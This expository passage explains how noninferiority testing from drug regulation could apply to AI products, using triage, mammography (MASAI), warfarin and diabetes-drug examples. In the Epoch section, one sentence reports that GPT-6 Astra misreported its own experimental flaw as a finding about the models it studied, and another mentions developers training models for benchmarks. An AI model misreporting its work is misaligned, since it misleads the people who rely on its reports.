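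According to Global Railway Review, the EU's 2009 railway safety method allows a developer to justify the risk of a significant change by comparison with a reference system or by following established codes of practice. If neither method is possible, the developer can estimate the risk directly. In training slides on the method, Castellani (2017) shows an independent assessment running alongside the developer's own analysis.

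GAMAB would suit an AI that replaces an older automatic system with a good safety record. It is harder to apply when the AI replaces people whose mistakes nobody has recorded.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must be aimed at ensuring that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

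A vehicle could meet one aim without meeting the other. If it drove better than the average motorist but worse than a careful one, it could make the roads safer and still fall short of the first standard. If it drove as well as a careful motorist but was so cheap that people gave up trains for it, the extra traffic could cause more deaths.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department's June 2026 consultation on draft principles, *Automated vehicles*, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or able to drive well but not always careful. Any human driving data that a company uses for comparison should come from unimpaired, attentive drivers who follow the rules,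 in comparable places and conditions. This stops a developer from weakening the comparator with data from bad drivers or dangerous roads.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a driver who never causes an accident, or requiring them to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much safer. Some respondents to the government's later call for evidence thought "careful and competent" too low for machines that never get tired. The department replies in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one would delay vehicles expected to make the roads safer.

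Defining the chosen standard is difficult. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually concrete definition for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. A similar outside qualification would also help a regulator of X-ray software.

The British government has not set a numerical target. The department argues that there are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to produce statistically meaningful results soon, that local collision records can be unreliable, and that collision figures arrive too late for a decision on authorization. It proposes to assess behavior instead, such as how a vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. The main part of the Act is not yet in force, and the government can't authorize vehicles under it until the principles take effect. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association,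 reported that the principles are expected to go to Parliament in 2027.

The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This is a plausible prediction, but a vehicle could brake smoothly and obey every sign in its tests and still crash in situations that a careful person would handle easily.

### When the measure isn't what matters

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients. Researchers often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, for example, because blood pressure can change within weeks, whereas counting strokes takes years and many more patients. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the real outcome. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular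 heartbeats, which doctors associated with sudden death. More patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

Benchmark scores are surrogates too. A buyer wants to know whether an AI can do a job, but the score measures how well it did on a set of test tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why test performance differs from performance on the job. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, not with people. They tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

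The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and also tests models on work that its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round of these tests in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help. Graders applied the same standards they use for employees.

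The November round again covered six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index. A regulator who had seen only the index would have known which models were strongest, but not that they all fell below that standard.

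The tasks came from one employer with its own tastes in charts and prose, so the same models might do acceptable work elsewhere. But the result is good evidence that a top score on a broad index doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular job.

Even when a test uses real tasks, regulators have to choose which outcome to measure. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric points on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. A regulator who counted only rubric points would conclude that the leading models were about two-thirds of the way to passing, even though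 none of their work was acceptable as submitted.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures the share of whole freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, the highest at the time. This outcome is closer to what a client cares about, but regulators shouldn't set the pass mark at 100%, because a second professional would also sometimes do worse than the first.

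Broad indexes can also hide differences between types of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall scale but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A regulator that has to rely on benchmarks should at least choose ones that cover the job the AI would do.

Benchmarks can still support other evidence. The FDA may accept one noninferiority trial instead of two if a very persuasive biological measure, such as tumor shrinkage, confirms that the new drug acts like the old one. A benchmark could similarly support a test of real work.

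### Worked example: an AI that triages emergency patients

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI for triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment. The AI marks each patient "urgent" or "can wait". Of 1,000 people who arrive at an emergency department, 100 are critically ill. An expert panel later reviews the records and marks those 100 "urgent" and the other 900 "can wait".

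The new AI agrees with the panel on 940 patients. It marks 80 of the 100 critically ill patients as urgent, and 78 of them receive treatment in time. The table shows the corresponding figures for each comparator. To leave out chance and margins, we assume the figures are exact and the AI passes if it does at least as well as the comparator.

| Comparator | Agreement with panel, of 1,000 | Critically ill marked urgent, of 100 | Critically ill treated in time, of 100 |
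|---|---|---|---|
| No triage; patients seen in order of arrival | 900 (AI passes) | 0 (AI passes) | 40 (AI passes) |
| Average nurse | 805 (AI passes) | 85 (AI fails) | 74 (AI passes) |
| Competent triage nurse | 842 (AI passes) | 92 (AI fails) | 83 (AI fails) |
| Best software in use | 888 (AI passes) | 78 (AI passes) | 75 (AI passes) |
| Nurses working with an approved AI | 894 (AI passes) | 94 (AI fails) | 90 (AI fails) |

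The AI passes against every comparator when the measure is agreement with the panel. But seeing patients in order of arrival, which is the same as marking everyone "can wait", also scores higher than the nurses and the existing software. Most patients can wait, so a system can score well on this measure while missing every urgent patient.

If the outcome is how many critically ill patients are marked urgent, the AI does worse than the average nurse, missing 20 patients instead of 15. But more critically ill patients receive treatment in time with the AI. The average nurse marks 265 patients as urgent, 180 of them unnecessarily, so some critically ill patients wait behind people who are in no danger. The AI marks only 120 patients as urgent, so the queue is shorter.

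Timely treatment is the best of the three outcomes. It is still a surrogate for survival, but it reflects both missed patients and false alarms. Because it depends on the length of the queue, the developer can't measure it from stored records and would have to test the AI in a working emergency department.

The right comparator depends on how the hospital does triage now. If the AI replaced competent triage nurses, five fewer critically ill patients in every 100 would get treatment in time. If it replaced nurses who already work with an approved AI, 12 fewer would. In a small hospital with nobody to do triage at night, however, 38 more would get treatment in time, and keeping the AI out would be hard to justify.

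The regulator should fix the comparator and the outcome before the test begins. The FDA lets drug companies use a different outcome from the one in the original trials if the old data show the comparator's effect on it, but it does not let them search through many outcomes for the one with the largest past effect. If the developer of the triage AI could choose the outcome after the test, it could report only agreement with the panel and truthfully advertise that its product beat competent nurses by almost ten percentage points.

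## Setting the margin for performance

The regulator of the triage AI now has competent triage nurses as the comparator and the number of critically ill patients treated in time as the outcome. It still has to decide how large a shortfall from the nurses' result, in patients per 100, the trial must rule out. Drug regulators calculate this margin from the comparator's past results, and most of their steps also apply to AI.

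### From past trials to M1

The calculation begins with a meta-analysis, which pools all past trials of the comparator against a placebo to estimate its average effect, with a confidence interval. If the trials' results vary more than chance would explain, statisticians use a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and usually gives a wider interval.

M1 is the conservative end of that interval, as it was for reteplase. If there was only one past trial, analysts can't tell how much the effect varies, so the FDA suggests that a careful analyst could use the conservative end of a 99% interval instead.

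The average would be a poor choice for M1, because the true effect is about as likely to be below it as above it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) shows the risk of treating an estimate as a guaranteed minimum. It studied AI models that attach a probability to each answer, so that software can act alone on answers above a confidence threshold, with a promised level of accuracy. Setting the threshold from the accuracy measured on a sample led to accuracy below the promised level in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that allows for sampling error achieved the promised level in all 190.

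Analysts next ask whether the comparator still works as well as it used to. If it probably doesn't, they "discount", or reduce, M1. The FDA advises against doing this automatically, such as by always halving M1, and wants a specific reason and, where possible, data. For example, if the old trials found a smaller effect in women, and the new trial has a higher share of women, the old results show roughly how far to reduce M1. An X-ray program might need a discount because sharper scanners now help radiologists find tumors that only the program used to catch.

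As with the clot-dissolving drugs, analysts must also choose whether to measure the effect as a difference or a ratio. Suppose an approved program cuts the share of tumors that radiologists miss from 16% to 10%. If it makes the same proportional cut in a hospital where they miss 8%, the share falls to 5%. The gain there is 3 points, so an M1 of 6 points would be twice the real effect. The FDA has found that ratios are steadier than differences in heart trials. Whether this is also true for AI is an open question, which a regulator could investigate by comparing past studies of the program in different hospitals.

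### How much of the effect a new product may lose

M2, the largest acceptable loss, is chosen after M1 because choosing a fraction of an effect makes sense only once the effect is known. In large heart trials M2 is usually half of M1. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs have very large effects, it is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points.

The FDA may accept a wider margin if treatment failure is reversible, or if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or some other advantage. It may want a narrower one if the comparator's effect is so large that a company can prove, without an enormous trial, that the new drug keeps most of it. Practical limits also explain why margins are so often set to preserve half the comparator's effect. The FDA says that proving a drug keeps 60% or more would often take an impractically large trial.

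Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version offered no new definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. The complaint was reasonable, but no formula can determine how many extra missed tumors a hospital should accept for faster results. A regulator can at least publish M2, and its reasons for choosing it, before the test.

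### The warfarin example

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Warfarin, an old blood thinner, prevents many of them. The SPORTIF V trial compared warfarin with a new blood thinner, ximelagatran. The FDA uses this case to show the whole calculation of a margin.

Six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin appeared between 1989 and 1993. In all six, patients on warfarin had fewer strokes and other clots. The difference was statistically significant in five, and the sixth had stopped early after other trials reported good results. One trial enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning attack, and its placebo patients had far more strokes and other events than those in the other trials. But warfarin reduced risk by a similar proportion in that trial, which supports using a ratio.

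The pooled relative risk was 0.361, with a 95% interval from 0.248 to 0.527. In other words, patients on warfarin had about 36% as many events as patients on placebo, and cautiously no more than 53%. The FDA turned the cautious figure around to find what patients would lose if the new drug did nothing:

M1 = 1 / 0.527 = 1.898

A useless drug would therefore lead to about 90% more events than warfarin. The FDA then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of warfarin's effect. Because ratios multiply, it halved the effect on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as taking the square root:

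M2 = √1.898 = 1.378

Patients who lost half the effect twice would then lose all of it, since 1.378 × 1.378 is 1.898. Halving the 90% increase directly would have given a wider margin of about 1.45, so the protocol has to state the scale as well as the fraction. The choice matters less when effects are small. For tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug, the FDA halved the effect on the ordinary scale and got a margin of 1.14, while a logarithmic scale would have given 1.13. The drug's upper limit was 1.104, so it would have passed either way.

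Warfarin might not have worked as well in SPORTIF V as in the earlier trials, because 81% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32% to 55% in the earlier trials. The FDA nevertheless applied no further discount in its example.

In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times as many events as patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above M2, so the company did not show that its drug keeps half of warfarin's effect. It is also above M1, so by this method the company did not show that the drug works at all. Yet the interval includes 1, so the ordinary test would have found "no significant difference" from warfarin.

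### Fixed margins and the synthesis method

The calculation above uses the fixed-margin method. It needs two 95% intervals, one from the old trials to set M1 and one from the new trial to compare with the margin. The synthesis method combines the old and new results into one estimate of how the new drug would have done against placebo, with a single interval. Under this method, the company doesn't have to give M1 or M2 a numerical value in advance, but it does have to specify what fraction of the comparator's effect the new drug must keep.

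The two methods differ in how they add up uncertainty. Write SE-old for the standard error of the old trials' result, a measure of its likely sampling error, and SE-new for that of the new trial. When testing whether the new drug has any effect, the methods in effect use these totals:

- Fixed margin: SE-old + SE-new
- Synthesis: √(SE-old² + SE-new²)

The first total is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is harder to pass. For warfarin and ximelagatran, SE-old is 0.154 and SE-new is 0.216 on a logarithmic scale, so the first total is 0.370 and the second is 0.265.

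The best estimate from these trials is that ximelagatran halves the risk compared with placebo (0.361 × 1.39 = 0.50). The 95% interval is 0.30 to 0.84 under the synthesis method, which is enough to show that the drug beats placebo, but 0.24 to 1.03 under the fixed-margin method, which is not enough because it includes 1. Neither method shows that the drug keeps half of warfarin's effect. The FDA calculates test statistics of −0.789 for synthesis and −0.618 for the fixed margin, and a pass requires −1.96 or lower.

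EFSPI, the European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected to the stricter method. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, it complained that the 2010 draft set different standards of proof for drugs tested against placebo and drugs tested against an existing treatment, a concern the ximelagatran figures illustrate. The FDA defends the extra strictness on the grounds that the existing treatment may no longer work as well as it did. In its final guidance, the agency recommends the fixed margin for M1 but accepts synthesis for M2 if the company justifies the constancy assumption.

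The FDA's worry is reasonable, but the allowance doesn't match it very well, because its size depends on the two standard errors and not on how much medicine has changed. If the old trials were very large, SE-old is close to zero and the two totals are almost equal, even if the trials are forty years old. A regulator who doubts an old result should still discount M1 and state the reason.

For AI, the fixed margin has the practical advantage that everyone can see the number before the test begins. Developers can use it to plan the size of their studies, and patients' groups can object if it is too generous.

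### When no margin is possible

Sometimes the old trials can't support any margin. By 1993, six large placebo-controlled trials had examined whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. In five of them, patients on aspirin were 17% to 30% less likely to die than those on placebo. In the sixth, AMIS, they were 12% more likely to die. AMIS was by far the largest, with about 4,500 of the roughly 10,800 patients.

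The random-effects estimate for all six trials was a relative risk of 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The cautious end is above 1, so aspirin may not prevent these deaths, and there is no M1 to divide. The FDA does not let analysts leave out AMIS just because of its result. Counting second heart attacks as well as deaths lowers the cautious end to about 1.0, but the margin would still be so close to zero that no realistic trial could be large enough.

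Doctors still had good reason to prescribe aspirin, and its official prescribing information recommended it for preventing death or another heart attack. But a treatment can be approved and widely used, yet unsuitable as the comparator in a noninferiority trial. The same could be true of an AI tool. If five small studies by its developer found that it helped doctors, and the largest independent study found that it didn't, a regulator shouldn't approve a competitor for performing almost as well. The competitor would have to prove superiority, for example by showing that doctors do better with its tool than without any.

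Regulators can sometimes set a margin without placebo trials. Nobody ran placebo-controlled trials of the standard antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, but medical records from 1929 to 1962 show that 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated patients. The FDA considers a margin of about 10 percentage points valid because the gap is too large to be plausibly explained by differences between the groups of patients. It would not accept a 15-point margin if records showed that 40% of patients recovered without treatment and 55% with it. Old records might support a margin for software in a clinic where X-rays would otherwise go unread, but not for software that slightly improves on a good radiologist.

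### How many cases an AI developer needs

A hypothetical approved AI tool finds 90% of patients with a certain disease. In pooled trials, it finds more of them than clinicians do alone, and the lower end of the interval for that gain is 6 percentage points, so M1 is 6 points. If the regulator wants a new tool to keep at least half of that gain, M2 is 3 points, or 30 more missed patients per 1,000 with the disease than the approved tool misses.

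Regulators can reasonably measure the gain against unaided clinicians rather than against nothing. The FDA did something similar for Xeloda, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. Xeloda was compared with a combination of two drugs, and the FDA counted only what the second drug added to the first. This was a cautious estimate of the combination's whole effect, because the first drug probably helped too.

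The developer can now work out how many patients with the disease it needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [2 × 0.9 × 0.1] / 0.03² ≈ 2,100

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly passing a tool that is 3 points worse to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a tool as good as the approved one a 90% chance of passing. The term in brackets reflects how much chance affects the results when each tool finds 90% of cases. The last number is the margin. The formula squares it, so halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. The table shows how this number changes with the margin and the new tool's real performance.

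| Margin | Cases the new tool really finds | Patients with the disease needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (M1) | 90% | 525 |
| 3 points (M2) | 90% | 2,100 |
| 3 points (M2) | 91% | 1,130 |
| 3 points (M2) | 89% | 4,930 |
| 1 point | 90% | 18,900 |

The developer needs fewer cases if both tools read the same stored scans. The number needed then depends on how often only one tool finds the disease. If that happens in 8% of cases, the developer needs about 930 cases in total instead of 4,200. This works only if the study measures what the tools detect, rather than what happens to the patients.

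These figures count only people who have the disease. If one patient in 100 has it, a group with 2,100 cases needs 210,000 patients.

### MASAI, a trial with more than 100,000 women

The Swedish trial MASAI shows these choices in practice. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI tested whether AI could safely reduce their workload.

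Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, about nine-tenths of them, and two read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The radiologists knew which group each image belonged to. However, they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the better readers could not all choose the AI group.

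The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI.

The trial also included a safety check after 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in ordinary screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported rates of 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it. The ratio was 1.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5, which is good evidence against a decline but does not quite prove an improvement.

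With all the women included, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). They did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and raised almost the same number of false alarms in both groups.

The interval-cancer results followed in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit was below the margin of 1.20, the trial showed noninferiority. It did not show superiority, because the data are compatible with anything from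 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The program's developer, ScreenPoint Medical, nevertheless announced a "12% reduction" in interval cancers in *MASAI RCT* (2026).

AI also passed more narrowly than the size of the trial suggests. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33, and AI would have failed despite doing as well as the comparison group. Lång and colleagues had expected at least an 80% chance of passing with 100,000 women. By the standard formula for ratios, the chance is that high only if AI prevents nearly a quarter of interval cancers. If AI made no difference, the chance was about one in four, and raising it to 80% would have taken about 270,000 women in each group.

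Lång and colleagues did not derive the margin from an M1. They explain that they chose 20% by considering the radiologists' workload together with the number of interval cancers. That trade-off is legitimate, but it doesn't establish how much of the comparator's benefit a 20% increase would remove. The loss would be small relative to the benefit of screening over no screening, but it could be large relative to the benefit of two radiologists over one. A meta-analysis they cite found that a second reader detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Twenty percent of the control group's interval cancers is 0.35 per 1,000. Even if every cancer caught only by the second reader would otherwise have become an interval cancer, the margin would allow AI to lose four-fifths of the second reader's benefit.

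The noninferiority result is therefore weak evidence that AI-supported reading is better than one radiologist without AI. The 76 extra cancers found at screening are stronger evidence, though they came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and others might have surfaced more than two years later. Many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors, and the researchers found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

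An expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* says the MASAI results may not apply elsewhere, because the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. A regulator could reasonably rely on MASAI to approve this system for similar clinics, but a different system would need its own evidence. Outside mammography, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities comes from randomized trials in colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

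### What a test with 15 tasks can prove

Many AI tests are far smaller. Suppose a developer wants to replace an approved AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, with a cheaper one. It sets a margin of 10 percentage points and gives both agents the same 15 tasks. Each agent completes 12, but on four of the tasks one agent succeeds and the other fails. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from the cheaper agent being about 26 points worse to about 26 points better.

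Even if the two agents got the same result on all 15 tasks, the new one would not pass, because it could still fail on up to 22% of the wider set of tasks that the old one can do. An equally good agent that disagreed with the old one as often as in the first example would need about 280 tasks to have a 90% chance of passing.

Researchers sometimes report null results carefully. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, developed a way to make agents follow strict rules, such as refunding a customer only after checking their identity. They describe the effect on the agent's usefulness as "a null at pilot scale", and don't claim that the rules didn't make the agent less useful.

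A developer might enlarge the test by running each of the 15 tasks 20 times, but the 300 results wouldn't be independent. Although AI agents usually behave a little differently on each run, a new agent that can't read a certain file format will fail a task that uses the format nearly every time, so the twentieth failure adds almost no information.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a simple formula:

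effective number = total runs / [1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is one half, the 300 runs give about as much information as 29 independent runs. Even a thousand runs per task would give no more than 30 independent runs would. More runs give a better estimate of how the agents do on these 15 tasks, which is enough only if the agents' whole job consists of those tasks.

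Medical data have the same problem when one patient contributes several images. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) presents a noninferiority test for two models that have classified the same grouped data. The test adds up the errors within each patient, then measures how much the totals vary between patients. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored the grouping underestimated the uncertainty, which makes intervals too narrow and lets models that should fail pass too often. The method needs many groups, so it can't make a test with 15 tasks reliable either.

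A regulator should therefore set a minimum number of separate tasks or patients, rather than a minimum number of results, and require the developer to group the results by task or patient when analyzing them.

### Several outcomes and groups of patients

A tool can find more tumors by raising more alarms, so a regulator will usually want one margin for tumors found and another for false alarms. If the tool has to pass every test, adding tests makes it harder for a good tool to get through without making it easier for a bad one. A tool with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. If passing any one of the five were enough, a tool that should fail all of them would have about a 12% chance of approval, compared with 2.5% for a single test. When one pass is enough, the FDA may ask for wider intervals, and it wants companies to plan the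 order of their tests carefully. Outcomes that measure injury rather than performance need their own limits, since serious harm is often too rare for these formulas.

A new tool can also match the approved tool on average but do worse for some patients. Suppose that 80% of patients with the disease are scanned on modern machines and 20% on old portable ones. The approved tool finds 90% of cases on both. The new tool finds 92% on the modern machines and 82% on the portable ones, so its average is also 90% and it can pass a test with a 3-point margin. But its detection rate for patients scanned on portable machines is 8 points lower than the approved tool's, a loss larger than the approved tool's entire proven advantage over unaided clinicians.

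Brom and Weigang found large differences of this kind between languages and subjects. They used English text to set a commercial model's confidence threshold so that its confident answers would be right 95% of the time. Its confident answers reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language versions. They also gave a free model extra training to match the commercial one in four subject areas. It needed between 250 and 8,000 labeled examples to become noninferior in three of them, and in the fourth no number they tried was enough.

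In MASAI, AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers at all ages and levels of breast density. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the same is true across racial and ethnic groups.

Proving noninferiority separately in every group requires a larger trial. In the portable-machine example, a trial with 2,100 cases per arm would include only 420 per arm from portable machines. Even if the two tools did equally well on those cases, the confidence interval would extend to a shortfall of about 4 points, which is too wide for a 3-point margin. The developer would need about 10,500 cases per arm, or a study that recruits a larger share of patients scanned on portable machines. The regulator could also accept a wider margin for this group, such as 5 points, if past trials show that the approved tool's gain on portable machines is larger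 than that. If they don't, the regulator could approve the new tool for modern machines only.

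## Limiting added harm when harm is rare

A product can pass its performance tests and still hurt more people than what it replaces. Suppose an AI that sets painkiller doses in hospitals controls pain as well as pharmacists do, so it passes a noninferiority test. But it orders a dangerous overdose for one patient in 2,000, five times the pharmacists' rate of one in 10,000. If the AI sets doses for 1,000 patients in a trial, there is a 61% chance that none of them gets an overdose, and the developer could then truthfully report that the trial had none.

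Safety therefore needs a test with its own harm limit. The evidence must rule out any increase in a harm, relative to the comparator, that exceeds this limit. As in a noninferiority test, the developer has to supply the proof. The limit, like M2, is a matter of judgment.

### A two-stage limit for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the FDA set a harm limit for all new drugs for type 2 diabetes. Until then it had approved them for lowering blood sugar, a surrogate for preventing complications such as kidney damage. Regier, Venkat and Close (2016), in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*, explain that the trials typically lasted six months and often excluded people with heart disease, the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes.

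An FDA background paper (2018) lists the results that had caused alarm. In pooled trials, 35 of 2,374 patients taking the drug muraglitazar died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which was already on sale, suggested that it increased heart attacks by 43%.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to compare heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease on the new drug with those in a control group. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 at the time of application, the company usually needed no further trial.

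The FDA also considered the best estimate, warning that a 50% increase in risk would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the range was below 1.8.

The precision of such a trial depends on how many heart attacks, strokes and deaths occur, more than on how many patients take part. For two groups of equal size and a drug that adds no risk, the total number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing is roughly:

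events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

The table applies this formula to several limits and shows how many extra events each limit would allow if 20 in 1,000 patients normally had an event each year.

| Upper limit on risk ratio | Extra events allowed per 1,000 patients a year | Events needed in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 122 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 256 |
| 1.3 | 6 | 611 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 4,630 |

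The second stage thus needs about five times as many events as the first. Splitting the proof into two stages let patients get new drugs sooner, but some would take a drug before anyone had ruled out a 30% increase in risk.

The FDA told companies to enroll older and sicker patients so that their trials would record enough events. It also wanted independent experts to review each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

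These changes produced far more evidence. In 2008 the company developing saxagliptin had recorded only 40 cardiovascular events in all its trials. Even if two equal groups had each had half of those events, the upper end of the interval would have been about 1.86, too high to pass the first stage. The later trial of saxagliptin recorded 1,222 events, enough to bring the upper end down to about 1.12 if the drug made no difference.

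### What the trials found, and why the FDA changed course

By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, and FDA staff concluded that none of the drugs increased cardiovascular risk. Some reduced it. Empagliflozin cut the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 14%, and liraglutide cut it by 13%.

The trials also uncovered harms for which the FDA had set no limit. More patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. A large randomized trial may reveal harms that a regulator couldn't set limits for because nobody had thought of them.

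However, the comparisons were flawed because in most of the trials, patients on placebo had higher blood sugar than those on the new drug (Taylor and Leslie, *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs*). Doctors could have increased the placebo patients' other treatments, but often didn't. Better blood sugar control might therefore explain some of the benefits, and could also have masked a small direct harm to the heart.

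An active comparator can hide harm in another way. The company testing linagliptin compared it with an older drug, glimepiride, whose effect on the heart was unknown. If glimepiride damaged the heart, linagliptin could have done equal damage and passed. According to Hirshberg and Katz in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, the FDA also asked for a placebo trial.

Hirshberg and Katz, who worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* reports a cost of nearly $250 million for one trial with more than 14,000 diabetic patients. Almost 50,000 people took part in the first six trials. Critics interviewed by Regier and colleagues would have preferred to spend the money on other questions, such as which diabetes drugs work best. According to AJMC's *narrow vote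 calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes*, the American Diabetes Association accepted that the trials added to drug costs but rejected the claim that they discouraged new drugs.

In October 2018 an FDA advisory panel voted 10 to 9 that companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. But the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that most members wanted to replace the two stages, and many favored a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.

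The FDA went further in March 2020 and withdrew the guidance. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft replacement, notes that none of the trials had found an increased risk of the events the limit was meant to catch. By then the agency had also cleared rosiglitazone, the drug behind much of the original alarm. The draft asks for a minimum amount of experience with each new drug:

- 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials
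- 1,500 patients treated for at least a year
- 500 patients treated for at least two years

Many of the patients must be older or have heart or kidney disease. The FDA may still ask a company to rule out a given level of risk if a specific concern arises. Drug companies called even the new minimum unnecessarily large, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

The FDA had good reason to relax a costly rule after eight reassuring results. But those eight drugs came from only three classes, and most of the panel thought each drug should be judged on its own evidence. An AI regulator could similarly set a strict harm limit for the first few products of a type and a looser one once several have passed. The strict limit would apply again to any product that worked in a new way.

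### The rule of three

When a trial records no harm at all, statisticians can still calculate how much harm the data leave possible. If each case has the same probability p of causing harm, the probability that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without harm to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The dosing AI's 1,000 clean cases rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the pharmacists' rate. If the regulator wants the usual one-in-forty error rate for noninferiority tests, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.7.

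The value of a clean record also depends on how well researchers looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients researchers followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 patients are children and none is harmed, the rate among children could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

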